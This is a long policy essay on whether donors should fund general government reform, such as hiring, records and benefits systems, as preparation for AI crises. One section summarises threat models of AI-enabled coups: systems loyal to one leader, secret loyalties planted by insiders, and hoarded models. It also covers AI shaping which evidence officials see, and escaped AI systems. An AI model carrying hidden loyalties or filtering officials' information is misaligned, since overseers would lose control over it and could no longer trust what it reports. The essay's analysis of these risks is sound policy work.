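Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews call this "isomorphic mimicry", a term from biology, where a harmless snake may survive by looking like a poisonous one. A government can similarly keep its funding by adopting laws, agencies and plans that look like those of a well-run country. Donors encourage this without meaning to. They can check within a day whether parliament has passed a procurement law, but they might need years to find out whether officials have stopped giving contracts to their friends. If the next payment depends on the law, the government has much more reason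 to pass it than to enforce it.

Even the scores in the World Bank review partly measure form, since lower ratings mostly depend on whether a country has basics such as an approved budget or formal hiring rules. The evaluators warn that citizens may not notice better services until a country reaches 4 or 5 on the six-point scale. A rise from 2 to 3 would count as a success in the table above, even if citizens noticed no difference.

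Rich countries can make the same mistake. An American agency could announce that it hires for skills while its personnel officers keep screening résumés the way they screened Jack Cable's. This matters for AI crises because much of the preparation is on paper. A department can have an approved emergency plan and a list of its computer systems that looks complete, and discover only during an attack that the list is two years old.

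### The Recoding America Fund

While promoting her 2023 book on government failure, Pahlka kept hearing that her ideas lacked political backing. She told ChinaTalk that Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which designs funds for donors, suggested raising money to build it.

The resulting Recoding America Fund launched in autumn 2025 and plans to spend $120 million over six years. FedScoop's *In the age of DOGE, new venture aims war chest* names Arnold Ventures, Alta Futures and the Packard Foundation as early backers, but the fund still had a lot of money to raise at launch. The Packard Foundation's *Digital Harbor Foundation Inc* lists two 2025 grants for the fund totaling $650,000, or about half of 1 percent of the target. If the fund reaches its target, it will have $20 million a year to influence the federal government and as many states as it can.

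It has four aims:

- help governments hire, manage and keep the right people
- free those people from pointless procedure so that they can do the right work
- give them technology that suits the job
- let them test a policy on a small scale and adjust it, instead of fixing every detail in advance.

These are nearly all forms of general capacity. The fund's leaders talk about AI mainly as a tool government should use and a change it must keep up with, not as a source of emergencies. But the fund has ties to AI policy. Its advisory council includes Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on it, and one staff member worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department. Coefficient Giving has made a similar link by putting one director in charge of both its AI policy and its abundance work.

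The fund deliberately employs both Democrats and Republicans. Anne Healy, its chief executive, used to work at USAID, and Lauren Lombardo, its policy director, worked for the House Oversight Committee. Healy told Harvard Kennedy School that each party is likely to be divided over civil-service reform, so a law may need a coalition from parts of both. Bipartisan support could also make a reform harder to undo. The fund has avoided criticising DOGE, which may help it work with Republicans but could make some federal employees suspicious of it.

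By late 2026, the fund's clearest piece of work was helping North Carolina redesign its personnel system by paying for fellows to assist the state. The legislature had asked for the redesign, so the fund didn't have to persuade the state to reform. That fits the World Bank's experience that governments do better with reforms they choose. The fund should get only part of the credit if the redesign succeeds, since the state already wanted it. A new personnel system would take time to pass and longer to affect hiring, so there are no results to judge yet.

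Michael Leahy, a former chief information officer of Maryland, welcomed the fund but told FedScoop that he wanted more detail on which problems it would tackle and how. Robert Gordon, who leads its work with states, replied that people should judge the fund by what it does. That is a reasonable answer from a new organisation, as long as someone decides in advance what would count as success.

### What would a fair test look like?

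Donors can rarely tell how much of an improvement they caused. The budget law that the Institute for Government Research worked for may have owed more to a war than to the institute, and California's food-benefit numbers rose during a pandemic, which may explain part of the increase. Results can also arrive after the donor has moved on. Failures are harder to find than successes, since people remember the institute partly because its law passed, and hardly anyone remembers the private groups whose bills failed in committee.

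When a reform goes to many offices, a donor can measure its effect much better by choosing the order at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 county offices want help with hiring and the donor can pay for 20 this year, so it draws lots to choose them. A year later, the average time to hire someone has fallen from 100 days to 70 in the first 20 offices, and from 100 to 90 in those still waiting. The help therefore accounts for about 20 of the 30 days saved. Because all 40 offices had asked for help, the difference can't be explained by only the first group having wanted it.

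The donor would also have to choose a result that matters to the public. Faster hiring is useful only if the new hires can do the job, so an evaluator might count errors or unanswered calls as well. Someone independent should repeat the measurement two or three years after the grant ends, to see whether the offices have returned to their old practices.

A donor can't run this kind of trial on a national law, because there is only one Congress. But it could publish a list of the reforms it is backing, when it expects each to pass, and what should improve afterwards. That would stop it from reporting only its successes. It could also ask officials on both sides what they would have done without its help. Their answers would be imperfect evidence, but better than the donor's own account. The Effective Institutions Project, which advises donors on this kind of giving, could then learn from failures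 as well as successes.

None of these measurements would directly test readiness for an AI crisis. To test that, an evaluator could give all 40 offices the same surprise exercise, such as having them process dummy claims at ten times their usual workload, or giving them until the next morning to find every system that uses a particular encryption method. If the offices that had received help did no better than the others, a funder worried about AI would have important evidence that the help had not improved readiness, without waiting for a real emergency. Officials may behave differently when they know that nothing is at stake, and a funder with short AI timelines would have time for only a few rounds. But one exercise would probably cost far less than the reform it tests.

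## Could a more capable state help someone seize or keep power?

The dispute over DOGE's access to Social Security data raised the worry that a government could use better administration against its opponents. A funder who pays for better administration to prepare for AI therefore has to consider whether it could also help a president, a general or a party take control that nobody could later contest.

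### Two kinds of state power

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes despotic power, which is what rulers can do without negotiating with outside groups, from infrastructural power, which is the state's reach into society. A Roman emperor could order almost anyone's death but had trouble catching people who lived far from his soldiers. A modern democracy can collect tax from wages before workers are paid, but its head of government can't lawfully jail a critic.

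Mann combined the two into four types of state:

| | Little infrastructural power | Much infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Little despotic power** | Feudal, such as medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic, such as modern democracies |
| **Much despotic power** | Imperial, such as ancient Rome and Persia | Authoritarian, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

Better hiring, purchasing and records mostly add infrastructural power. Mann found that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen without a clear trend. This is somewhat reassuring, because if infrastructural power usually led to despotism, democracies should have become rarer as tax offices and telegraphs spread. Despotism can even reduce infrastructural power. Mann thought, for example, that Britain mobilised its society more fully in the Second World War than either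 Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union did.

But Mann also warned that the two may be connected in practice. A state with more reach makes more binding rules, and is then more likely to treat individuals and small minorities despotically, even if it remains weak against large groups that can fight back. Reach also matters after a takeover. Mann wrote that if a modern state had a despot, people would have nowhere to hide. General reform might therefore do little to make a takeover more likely but still make the result worse.

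### The shackled Leviathan

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson are less confident that a state can extend its reach without becoming despotic. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they argue that liberty survives only where the state is strong enough to keep order but not too strong for society to control. They call a strong state held in check by an equally strong society a "shackled Leviathan", after the sea monster Thomas Hobbes used to represent the state. In their account, liberty lasts only if state and society keep growing stronger together.

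Acemoglu and Robinson (2023), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. It has two players, an elite that controls the state and a society that tries to control the elite. The state's strength is *s* and society's is *x*, and both range from 0 to 1. Society's strength is its ability to organise, for example through parties, strikes and protests. In each period both sides can pay to build up strength, while some of what they already have wears away. They then compete for the country's income, and the elite wins if

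*s* ≥ *x* + luck

where luck is random and favours neither side on average.

How much each side invests depends on how far a little extra strength would improve its chances. Acemoglu and Robinson's simulation draws luck from a bell-shaped curve. If the two sides are equal, another 0.1 of strength raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. For a side that is 0.8 behind, the same gain raises its chance only from 0.6 to 2.1 percent, so it has little reason to invest. A side that is 0.8 ahead has little reason to invest either, since its chance would rise only from 99.4 to 99.9 percent. Building strength is also harder for a side that has very little, because a new protest movement has no organisers yet and a new tax system has no trained staff.

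The model has three stable outcomes. If the state and society start fairly even, competition drives both to full strength, which gives an inclusive state, the model's version of the shackled Leviathan. If the state starts far ahead, society stops competing and its strength falls to zero, leaving a despotic state. If society starts far ahead, the state's strength falls to zero. The despotic state ends up with less capacity than the inclusive one because rulers without a serious rival don't need to build more.

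Strengthening only the state can therefore have opposite effects in different countries. Where the state is very weak, it could start the competition between state and society that leads to an inclusive state. In a country where the two are balanced, it could make the state so much stronger that society stops competing. A funder who paid for this could leave the country with less freedom and, eventually, a less capable government.

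The inclusive outcome is stable, though, so a country near it will return to it after a small change, such as faster hiring in a few American agencies. Replacing much of the government's workforce with AI systems that obey one person would be a very large change. The model doesn't show how close any real country is to the point past which it would not return.

### Does the history fit the model?

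Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the three outcomes with Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro. Prussia and Switzerland had inherited similar institutions by 1600, but Prussia's central state was somewhat stronger. They argue that this early difference led Prussia to despotism, while Switzerland became inclusive.

Historians' work gives reasons to doubt this comparison. Eighteenth-century Prussia kept an army far larger than its population would suggest, while Switzerland had hardly any lasting central government before 1848. It's therefore odd to call Prussia the state with less capacity, at least for that period. Prussian society also doesn't seem to have given up. In *Ordinary Prussians* (2002), William Hagen used the records of one Brandenburg estate to show villagers bargaining with their lords and taking them to court. Christopher Clark's *Iron Kingdom* (2006) describes a central government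 that relied heavily on local nobles. Neither book responds to the model, but both describe a less one-sided contest than it requires.

South Korea and Taiwan both built capable bureaucracies under dictators and later became democracies. Their histories fit an older view, which Acemoglu and Robinson reject, that a strong state can come first and democracy afterwards.

A bigger problem with applying the model to coups is that it treats the whole elite as one player. In a coup, some officers and officials usually support the plotters while others refuse, so the model can't show which side reform would help.

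### Fewer people who could refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Citizens gathered to block them, many soldiers held back, and legislators got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it attributed the quick vote to the citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police following their orders only passively. South Korea has one of the world's more capable governments, but Yoon couldn't use that capacity without the cooperation of the people who worked in it.

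Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. They describe three dangers. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to the leader. A developer or an insider could build a secret loyalty into a system that others then use. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons.

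In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier apply the idea of the narrow corridor to everyday administration. They expect agencies to automate many decisions that officials now make with some discretion. This could make services faster and more consistent, but officials would lose the chance to object to decisions they no longer make.

An unlawful order can be more likely to succeed when it depends on fewer officials. Suppose it works only if every official involved complies, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing. With *n* officials, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 0.004 percent for 1,000 officials, 37 percent for 100 and 90 percent for 10.

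This conflicts with some general reforms. The unemployment office described earlier could handle a surge much better if software settled 96 percent of claims instead of 80. But it would also have far fewer examiners who might notice an order to reject claims from districts that voted for the opposition.

However, officials' decisions are correlated, because they hear the same news, answer to the same superiors and watch what their colleagues do. Suppose that nine unlawful orders in ten look legal enough that nobody refuses, and each official has a 10 percent chance of refusing the tenth. The average refusal rate is still 1 percent, but the chance that everyone complies is about 90 percent with 1,000 officials and about 93 percent with ten. Cutting the staff makes hardly any difference here, and it matters much more whether officials can tell that an order is unlawful.

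A ruler also rarely needs every official to cooperate. If a plan works with any 950 of 1,000 officials, ten scattered refusals won't stop it, and the ruler can replace the people who refused. But refusals can spread. When one commander openly disobeys, others may decide that the plot will fail and that they are safer opposing it.

AI systems' refusals would be even less independent than people's, because identical copies of one model will usually make the same choice. If developers could train a model to refuse unlawful orders reliably, its copies might resist a coup better than people would. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend such training, audits for secret loyalties, and rules that stop any one official from controlling most of the military's AI systems. But these safeguards would fail if the person giving the unlawful orders could also retrain or replace the model.

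### Evidence from China and from AI incidents

The best evidence that AI can help rulers keep power comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched more than 9,000 episodes of unrest with government purchasing records and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area.

The researchers tested whether the technology worked by using changes in the weather, which affect how many people protest but are outside the control of police and protesters. Weather that usually leads to protests led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. That is fairly good evidence that the technology helped limit unrest, although those places may also have policed protests more heavily in other ways. China was already a dictatorship, so the study shows how new technology can help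 a despotic government stay in control, not how someone could overthrow a democracy. It also shows that being good at purchasing can help a government repress people.

The evidence that capable government hides AI failures is much weaker. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) draws an analogy with imperial China, where emperors made the final decisions but chancellors and secretaries controlled which documents reached them. Niu argues that AI systems could gain similar influence by choosing the evidence and drafting the options that officials see. An agency that runs smoothly might then deal with AI failures internally, without the public ever learning of them.

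Niu's main example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically sent welfare recipients demands for money and left them to prove that they didn't owe it. Few could challenge the demands effectively, and Niu argues that the policy lasted long after complaints would have overwhelmed an office run by people. Robodebt is a good example of an automated system that made complaints harder, but its failure eventually became very public, and the scale of the injustice led to a Royal Commission.

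For statistical support, Niu compared the quality of online government services with entries in a public database of AI incidents, using ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. When a country's online-services score rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the database recorded any incident there the next year was about 10 percentage points lower. With only 80 observations, that result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A second test is significant at that level but relies on only six countries. Better online services had no clear association with the number of incidents per person.

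The database depends on news reports, so a country with no entries might have hidden its failures, avoided them or received less press coverage. Niu accepts that the data can't rule out that capable governments are safer. The study supports requiring agencies to report AI failures publicly, but it gives a funder almost no reason to avoid improving those agencies' services.

### Would a weaker state be safer?

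A weak government makes it easier for others to seize power. Bullock, Hammond and Krier worry about this as much as about despotism, because companies or armed groups with advanced AI could become too strong for a government to control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include the leaders of AI companies among the people who might attempt a coup. A government that can't hire good engineers would have to trust a company's claim that the systems it buys contain no hidden loyalties.

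The United States and Britain also already have extensive power to enforce their decisions. Mann observed more than 40 years ago that a modern state can enforce its will almost anywhere in its territory within a day. Someone who took control of either government would inherit its tax records, police and armed forces, and would gain little more from a better process for hiring engineers.

A merit-based civil service can be a check on attempts to seize or keep power, because officials risk less by refusing an unlawful order if a minister can't fire them for it. The Pendleton Act's effect on partisan newspapers suggests that protecting officials' jobs can weaken party machines, although the evidence is thin.

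But professional officials don't always resist. Germany had one of the world's most professional civil services in 1933. That April, a new law let the Nazi government dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents, and most other officials stayed and carried out the regime's orders. A government that can change the law can remove officials' job protection, and even officials whose jobs are secure may prefer to obey.

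Protected officials can also obstruct a legitimately elected government. An official who delays a lawful policy because they dislike it weakens democracy too, and outsiders can find this hard to distinguish from principled refusal.

### The dispute over Schedule Policy/Career

That problem is central to the American argument over Schedule Policy/Career, which makes some career officials easier to dismiss. President Trump created the category in October 2020 as Schedule F. President Biden revoked it, and Trump brought it back on the first day of his second term. In June 2026 he moved about 8,000 posts into the category, far fewer than the 50,000 the personnel office first estimated. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie 2026) reports that the posts include the chief of staff at the federal weather and oceans agency and two deputy directors who oversee medical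 research.

The posts make up only about a third of 1 percent of the federal workforce, but many are senior. The people in them might be the ones who decide whether to pass an unlawful order to everyone below them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that these employees lose the right to notice before dismissal and the right to appeal to an independent board afterwards, both of which career officials normally have. They also lose a legal protection for reporting wrongdoing without retaliation, which an independent office would otherwise investigate. Agencies must still generally follow competitive standards when they hire for these posts. So the rule keeps merit selection but removes protection from dismissal, which seems to have helped the post offices in the Pendleton study more than merit selection did.

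The administration says officials who influence policy should answer to the elected president, and agencies must be able to remove poor performers quickly. Its rule forbids patronage, loyalty tests and political discrimination, and the personnel director says whistleblower protections will continue. The concern about accountability is reasonable, but without the outside board and investigators, employees would depend much more on the administration to enforce its own promises.

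Critics think the category invites abuse. McKenzie reports that the American Federation of Government Employees, a large union, objects to a plan to pay these officials bonuses because agencies could reward those who advance the president's aims and fire the rest. The Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* (2026) highlights one of the grounds for quick removal, "subversion of presidential directives". That phrase could cover refusing an unlawful order as well as sabotaging a lawful policy, and after June's change an official fired for such a refusal would have no independent board to appeal to.

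Opponents have some reason to doubt the promise about loyalty tests. AFGE, which brought a separate case, reports that the personnel office asked job applicants to name one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would help advance it. In September 2026 a judge found that the question probably violated the right to free speech and blocked it nationwide. The office has since replaced the question.

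Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that the new category rests on an exception that Congress created for political appointees, not career staff. The administration relies on laws that let a president make necessary exceptions to the normal hiring system. The Congressional Research Service notes that an appeals court once rejected a similar change under a procedural law because the personnel office hadn't justified it properly. This time the president moved the posts himself, and courts can't review a president's orders under that law.

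The administration also argues that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, allows it to dismiss career officials despite the civil-service laws. If higher courts accepted this broader claim, it would matter more than the new category. In June 2026 a full federal appeals court took the rare step of agreeing to hear a case about such dismissals (Wagner 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October federal judge Jesse Furman rejected the Article II argument in another case, saying that accepting it would upset the balance of the whole constitutional system (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). In December a judge let one more challenge go ahead (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

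Until higher courts decide, nobody can be sure how well career officials are protected from dismissal. That uncertainty may already discourage officials from refusing orders, because they have to decide on the day whether to obey, and a ruling that their dismissal was illegal could come years later. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling removed most of the doubt about how well agency heads are protected.

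Britain puts fewer formal obstacles in a government's way. A 2010 law requires civil servants to be impartial and most appointments to be on merit, but a government with a majority in Parliament could change it with an ordinary vote.

### Reforms that add checks and reforms that add reach

A funder worried about takeovers can choose among reforms, because they affect a ruler's power in different ways:

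| Reform | Use in an AI crisis | Effect on a ruler's power |
|---|---|---|
| Merit hiring with job protection | Fills technical posts and keeps experienced staff | Adds reach, but also people who can refuse |
| Linking agencies' records | Finds people who need help | Adds reach |
| Automating claims and approvals | Handles a surge | Adds reach and removes people who could refuse |
| Technical staff for legislators | Improves emergency laws | Adds a check |
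| Inspectors general and auditors | Find weaknesses before a crisis does | Adds a check |
| Faster court decisions | Settle what an agency may do | Adds a check |

Legislators need technical staff because they can't limit a government's use of AI if they don't understand it. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment with about 140 staff, but stopped funding it in 1995. A similar office would also help in a crisis, since members might otherwise have to rely on AI companies or the White House to explain what went wrong.

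Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse from inside federal agencies, which gives them good access to information but leaves them exposed to dismissal by the president. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal but didn't reinstate the inspectors. GAO is harder for a president to control because it belongs to Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head. But GAO depends on agencies for information, and its list of DOGE staff was incomplete as a result.

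Courts can restrain a government, but they often act slowly. AFGE, a federal employees' union, reports that in September 2026 a judge ruled against a plan to cut the staff of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, by about half. The judge also penalised the government because officials had deleted messages about the cuts. The ruling upheld the law and also protected the government's ability to respond to disasters. But in July 2025 a court dismissed the union's challenge to the closure of USAID, and an appeals court still hadn't ruled by October 2026, long after most of the agency had gone.

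Checks can also delay the response to an emergency. If a judge had to approve every order to shut down a computer, an escaped AI system could spread before the judge ruled. It would usually be better to let officials act at once for a short period but require approval to continue. For example, an agency could order a data centre to disconnect some machines for 72 hours, and the order would lapse unless a court extended it.

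Some safeguards would hardly slow the government's work. When agencies link their records, the system could automatically log who searched for what and send a copy to an auditor outside the executive branch. Such logs would have made it easier to establish what DOGE staff did with Social Security data. An automated benefits system could require two officials to approve any change that affects more than 1,000 people. A new president might order staff to turn these features off, but the staff would then know that someone wanted to avoid being watched.

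In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the danger comes from one side getting far ahead of the other, which suggests funding the state's reach and the checks on it together. Of the reforms in the table, merit hiring with job protection comes closest to strengthening both. A donor who pays for linked records or automated decisions could require the outside log and the second approval as conditions of the grant, since adding them later would cost more and need the consent of whoever was then in power.

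## Should a funder treat AI as the main reason to pay for better government?

Faster hiring, simpler benefit rules and better records would bring gains such as shorter waits, fewer mistakes and lower costs as soon as they worked, even if no AI crisis ever came. They would help with AI only if they were in place when a crisis arrived and improved the response. A funder who supports a reform mainly because of AI is making a claim about how much it would help in a crisis, and evidence of shorter waits can't support that claim.

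### A worked example

Suppose a foundation scores possible grants on a single scale of benefit per dollar. In this invented example, the best AI-specific grant it can find scores 1.00, all from AI benefits. A general hiring reform that takes ten years to work scores 0.80 for ordinary benefits and 0.15 for AI benefits.

An AI-only funder, who ignores ordinary benefits, would choose the AI-specific grant because it provides 1.00 in benefits, compared with 0.15 from the reform. A broad funder, who counts all benefits, would also choose the grant, because the reform's total is only 0.95.

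Suppose the crisis is as likely to come within five years as after, and the foundation can get the same reform working in two years instead of ten. By the formula used earlier for reform delays, the chance that the reform is working before the crisis comes rises from 25 percent to about 76 percent. That triples the AI benefits to about 0.45.

| Grant | Ordinary benefits | AI benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
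| Best AI-specific grant | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hiring reform that takes ten years | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Hiring reform that takes two years | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.25 |

The broad funder should now choose the reform, but the AI-only funder still shouldn't. Even if the reform took effect on the day of the grant, its AI benefits would reach only 0.60. For the AI-only funder to choose it, the reform would have to help more in each crisis, or the AI-specific alternatives would have to be worse.

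AI accounts for just over a third of the faster reform's value, so it isn't the main benefit. But it changes the broad funder's decision, because without it the reform would be worth only 0.80, less than the AI-specific grant. This supports the middle version of the funding claim, that AI raises the priority of general reform, but not the strong version.

The hardest step is putting both kinds of benefit on one scale. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good with their careers, thinks extra work on the world's most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as extra work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries. If the ordinary benefits of better government belong with the familiar causes, they might score 0.01 instead of 0.80. The faster reform's total would then be 0.46, and the broad funder would make the same choice as the AI-only funder.

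That multiple depends on disputed views, including how much future generations matter and how soon AI will transform the world. 80,000 Hours says it is far from certain of its ranking. A donor who cares mainly about people alive in the United States today would give much more weight to the ordinary benefits of better government. Two funders could therefore agree about the effects of hiring reform and about AI timelines, yet disagree about whether to pay for the reform.

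### What would an AI motive change?

A funder motivated by AI would favour the offices that would have to act first in a crisis, such as a cyber agency, public-health laboratories and state unemployment offices. It would also pay for some spare capacity to handle a surge, even though an office that is efficient in normal times has few idle staff. With a median estimate of five years until a crisis, it would look for reforms that work within two or three years.

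At least five general reforms would still qualify:

- letting engineers and scientists assess applicants for technical jobs, starting in cyber and public-health agencies
- writing emergency contracts in advance for software repairs, laboratory tests and protective equipment
- listing the computer systems an agency relies on, and letting its staff install urgent security fixes without waiting for a committee
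- simplifying unemployment insurance rules, then testing the offices with a simulated surge of claims
- giving legislators their own technical staff.

Technical staff for legislators would do little in the first days of a crisis but would help later with emergency laws. Frazier, Watney and Carson (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss congressional expertise as one of several "boring" policy areas that may greatly affect how AI turns out.

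Other good reforms would drop out, including faster permits for housing and railways, a simpler student-aid form, more engineers to supervise road building, digital retirement records for federal employees, and a ten-year replacement of a government's whole pay and grading system. Some of these might do more good overall than anything on the first list. Keeping experienced road engineers seems to save California several times what it pays them, but they would be little help against an escaped AI system. Replacing the pay and grading system is relevant to almost any crisis and drops out only because it takes too long. A funder who expects the crisis in 25 years could reasonably include it if it would be hard to reverse.

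### How donors and career advisers have ranked institutions

People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, have argued for years about whether improving institutions should take priority over working on particular problems. They usually take "improving institutions" to mean helping them make better decisions, for example through forecasting. That only partly overlaps with helping a government carry out its decisions.

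80,000 Hours has become less enthusiastic about improving institutional decision-making. Its 2017 assessment, by Jess Whittlestone, placed the topic "among the most pressing problems to work on", as quoted by Moss, Clayton and Green. The EA Forum's topic page *Improving institutional decision-making*, last edited in 2022, records that 80,000 Hours rated it just below its four highest priorities. A staff member, ardenlk, then rewrote the assessment because readers had very different ideas of what it covered and people who had thought hard about the subject disagreed about what to do. The current version, *Improving decision making in key institutions*, rates the work as "recommended", with less confidence than other areas.

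In June 2025 the group took the topic off its ranked list. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that it had always been hard to rank ways of solving problems against the problems themselves, and says the work is still very important. So the removal was mostly a change in how the list is organised. But the group had also decided in April 2025 to concentrate on the transition to advanced AI, and its March 2026 list included AI tools for making better decisions and had no entry for general institutional reform.

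80,000 Hours' main doubt is perhaps whether institutions, especially bureaucratic ones, would adopt better ways of making decisions. Another of its objections is more relevant to choosing between grants. Someone who thinks climate change is by far the most urgent problem would probably do more by working directly on cutting emissions than by studying why governments neglect the long term. The same reasoning favours AI-specific grants. 80,000 Hours makes an exception when nobody can solve the urgent problem without first improving the institution. Replacing weakened cryptography probably qualifies, because more AI experts can't help a department that doesn't know which systems it owns.

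A Californian government reformer made the opposite case on the forum, arguing that weak state capacity holds back every cause effective altruists support. Even a good plan against pandemics is of little use if officials carry it out badly, and all of philanthropy is tiny compared with public spending. One example of weak capacity was a project to carry water under a river delta, whose environmental review ran to more than 20,000 pages and whose planning from 2021 to 2024 was expected to cost over $340 million. The reformer suggested fairly small grants, such as five-figure sums for groups of volunteer technologists to press their city governments for better services.

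This argument appeals most to donors with many causes. If a reform added 0.15 to each of six causes, it would be worth 0.90 to a donor who cared about all six, but 0.15 to one who cared only about AI.

Some readers weren't convinced. One pointed out that reform in California would mean defeating people who stand to lose money and a way of life they value, and asked how reformers would win the votes. Another thought that strengthening a state that doesn't serve human values is as dangerous as building powerful AI that doesn't, which is a version of the worry about power concentration. The doubt about winning applies most to water and housing, and much less to a cyber agency's new list of its computer systems, which hardly anyone has a reason to fight.

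An older argument for general reform is now much weaker. *AI & Policy 1/3*, written when governments had done almost nothing about transformative AI, recommends building flexible institutions with strong checks and balances. It accepts that narrower policies usually have a larger effect on their target, but says that few good ones could yet be identified, because nobody knew how the technology would develop, and that telling officials how powerful AI could become might start an arms race. By late 2026, governments knew that AI was powerful, and a funder could choose among many specific proposals, such as a properly staffed CAISI. The author also worried about motivated reasoning, because the paper recommended work in the author's own field. The same worry applies to anyone with a career in government reform or AI testing.

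### Choosing particular institutions

The Effective Institutions Project, founded in 2021, took a middle course by asking which institutions would be most worth improving. It gathered more than 1,200 candidates and cut them to 77, partly by asking 30 experts which institutions were the most powerful or influential. Volunteers and staff then wrote profiles of 41. For each, the project estimated how much good a well-designed $100 million effort could do, allowing for how hard the institution would be to influence and whether it would improve anyway.

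Seven institutions ranked in the top ten both for improving lives over ten years and for reducing the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse over a century. They were Amazon, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo, the Executive Office of the US President and the US National Security Council. Ten institutions accounted for more than 70 percent of the possible reduction in risk.

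These results, published in March 2022, support focusing on a few important offices rather than reforming a whole government. But the project spent only 250 to 300 hours on them and asked readers not to take its numbers literally. It estimated that $100 million a year could do as much good in a decade as saving 4 to 30 million lives. That is about $33 to $250 a life, which is low enough that a donor should be suspicious. The project calls its estimates something like an upper limit. Its long-term ranking also relied on a collection of risk estimates in which AI was much more dangerous than anything else, so AI companies were always likely to rank highly.

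Commenters asked how anyone would improve Amazon or the president's office. The project replied that it would study specific strategies later. That's fair, but a funder needs specific work to pay for, and a ranking of institutions doesn't identify any.

The method probably also favours institutions that make decisions over those that carry them out. Experts naming the most powerful bodies in the world are unlikely to think of New Jersey's unemployment office or a hospital's computer staff, although a crisis response could depend on both. The National Security Council is a better candidate than most because it is small and flexible and already coordinates American responses to emergencies. But presidents can easily reorganise it, so an improvement might not survive the next election.

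The project began by looking for the best ways to improve institutions in general, but it says in Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* that most of its resources now go to AI-specific work. It has organised workshops for AI funders and commissioned research on how bodies such as the National Security Council could respond better to AI. Its donors' interest in AI may have influenced this shift.

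### Who else would pay?

Donors with no particular interest in AI already pay to improve government services. The Packard Foundation made its larger grant to the Recoding America Fund under a programme for democracy, rights and governance. StateScoop reports that the fund has joined another non-profit in offering $10 million to improve state benefits systems. If such donors would pay for a reform anyway, an AI funder who pays first mostly frees those donors' money for something else.

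They won't pay for everything, though. Pahlka told ChinaTalk in 2026 that the fund had raised just under $40 million of its planned $120 million. Where a reform lacks money, sharing the cost can make it worth funding even for an AI-only funder. In the worked example, the faster reform yields 0.45 in AI benefits per dollar. If other donors cover 60 percent of the cost, each dollar from the AI-only funder yields about 1.13, more than the AI-specific grant does. This works only if the reform wouldn't happen without the AI funder's share. The funder could make that more likely by paying for features others would leave out, such as a surge test for a new benefits system.

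The value of the AI-specific alternative also depends on other donors. Specialist bodies have been small until now. LawAI (2026) notes that CAISI, the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute each had a smaller annual budget than the €190 million Meta reportedly offered one researcher. But far more money may be coming. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicts that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organisations. If those donors pay for the best AI-specific projects, the next-best one might score 0.40 instead of 1.00, and the two-year reform would then be the better choice even for a funder concerned only with AI. Private donors can't simply pay government testers' salaries, however, which limits how quickly this could happen.

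### Would an AI label help or harm reform?

An AI label can attract money from across the political spectrum. Fortune (2026) reports that RAISE US, a bipartisan non-profit that aims to protect workers from AI job losses, started with more than $500 million. That is over 12 times what the Recoding America Fund had raised, although the two have different purposes and may appeal to different donors.

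Labeling the work as AI preparation may also change what the money buys. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) and the Center for Civic Futures launched an "AI Readiness Project" to help governments in all 50 states use AI responsibly in public services. That could make agencies more productive, but an agency could use AI very well and still have no plan for a cyberattack.

For a reform coalition, the political risk is probably larger. General reform has supporters in both parties, and the Niskanen Center notes that members of Congress have formed a bipartisan caucus around abundance. The Recoding America Fund also relies on this broad support. Its chief executive, Anne Healy, described its work to FedScoop as "effective plumbing" that serves many different policies. Someone who distrusts AI companies can easily support general reform, but may not if it looks like part of the industry's programme.

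Critics have already made that connection. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* attacks a new centrist group aligned with the abundance agenda because its founder had lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle. The article shows how opponents could use the association, but one article doesn't show that reformers have lost any votes because of it.

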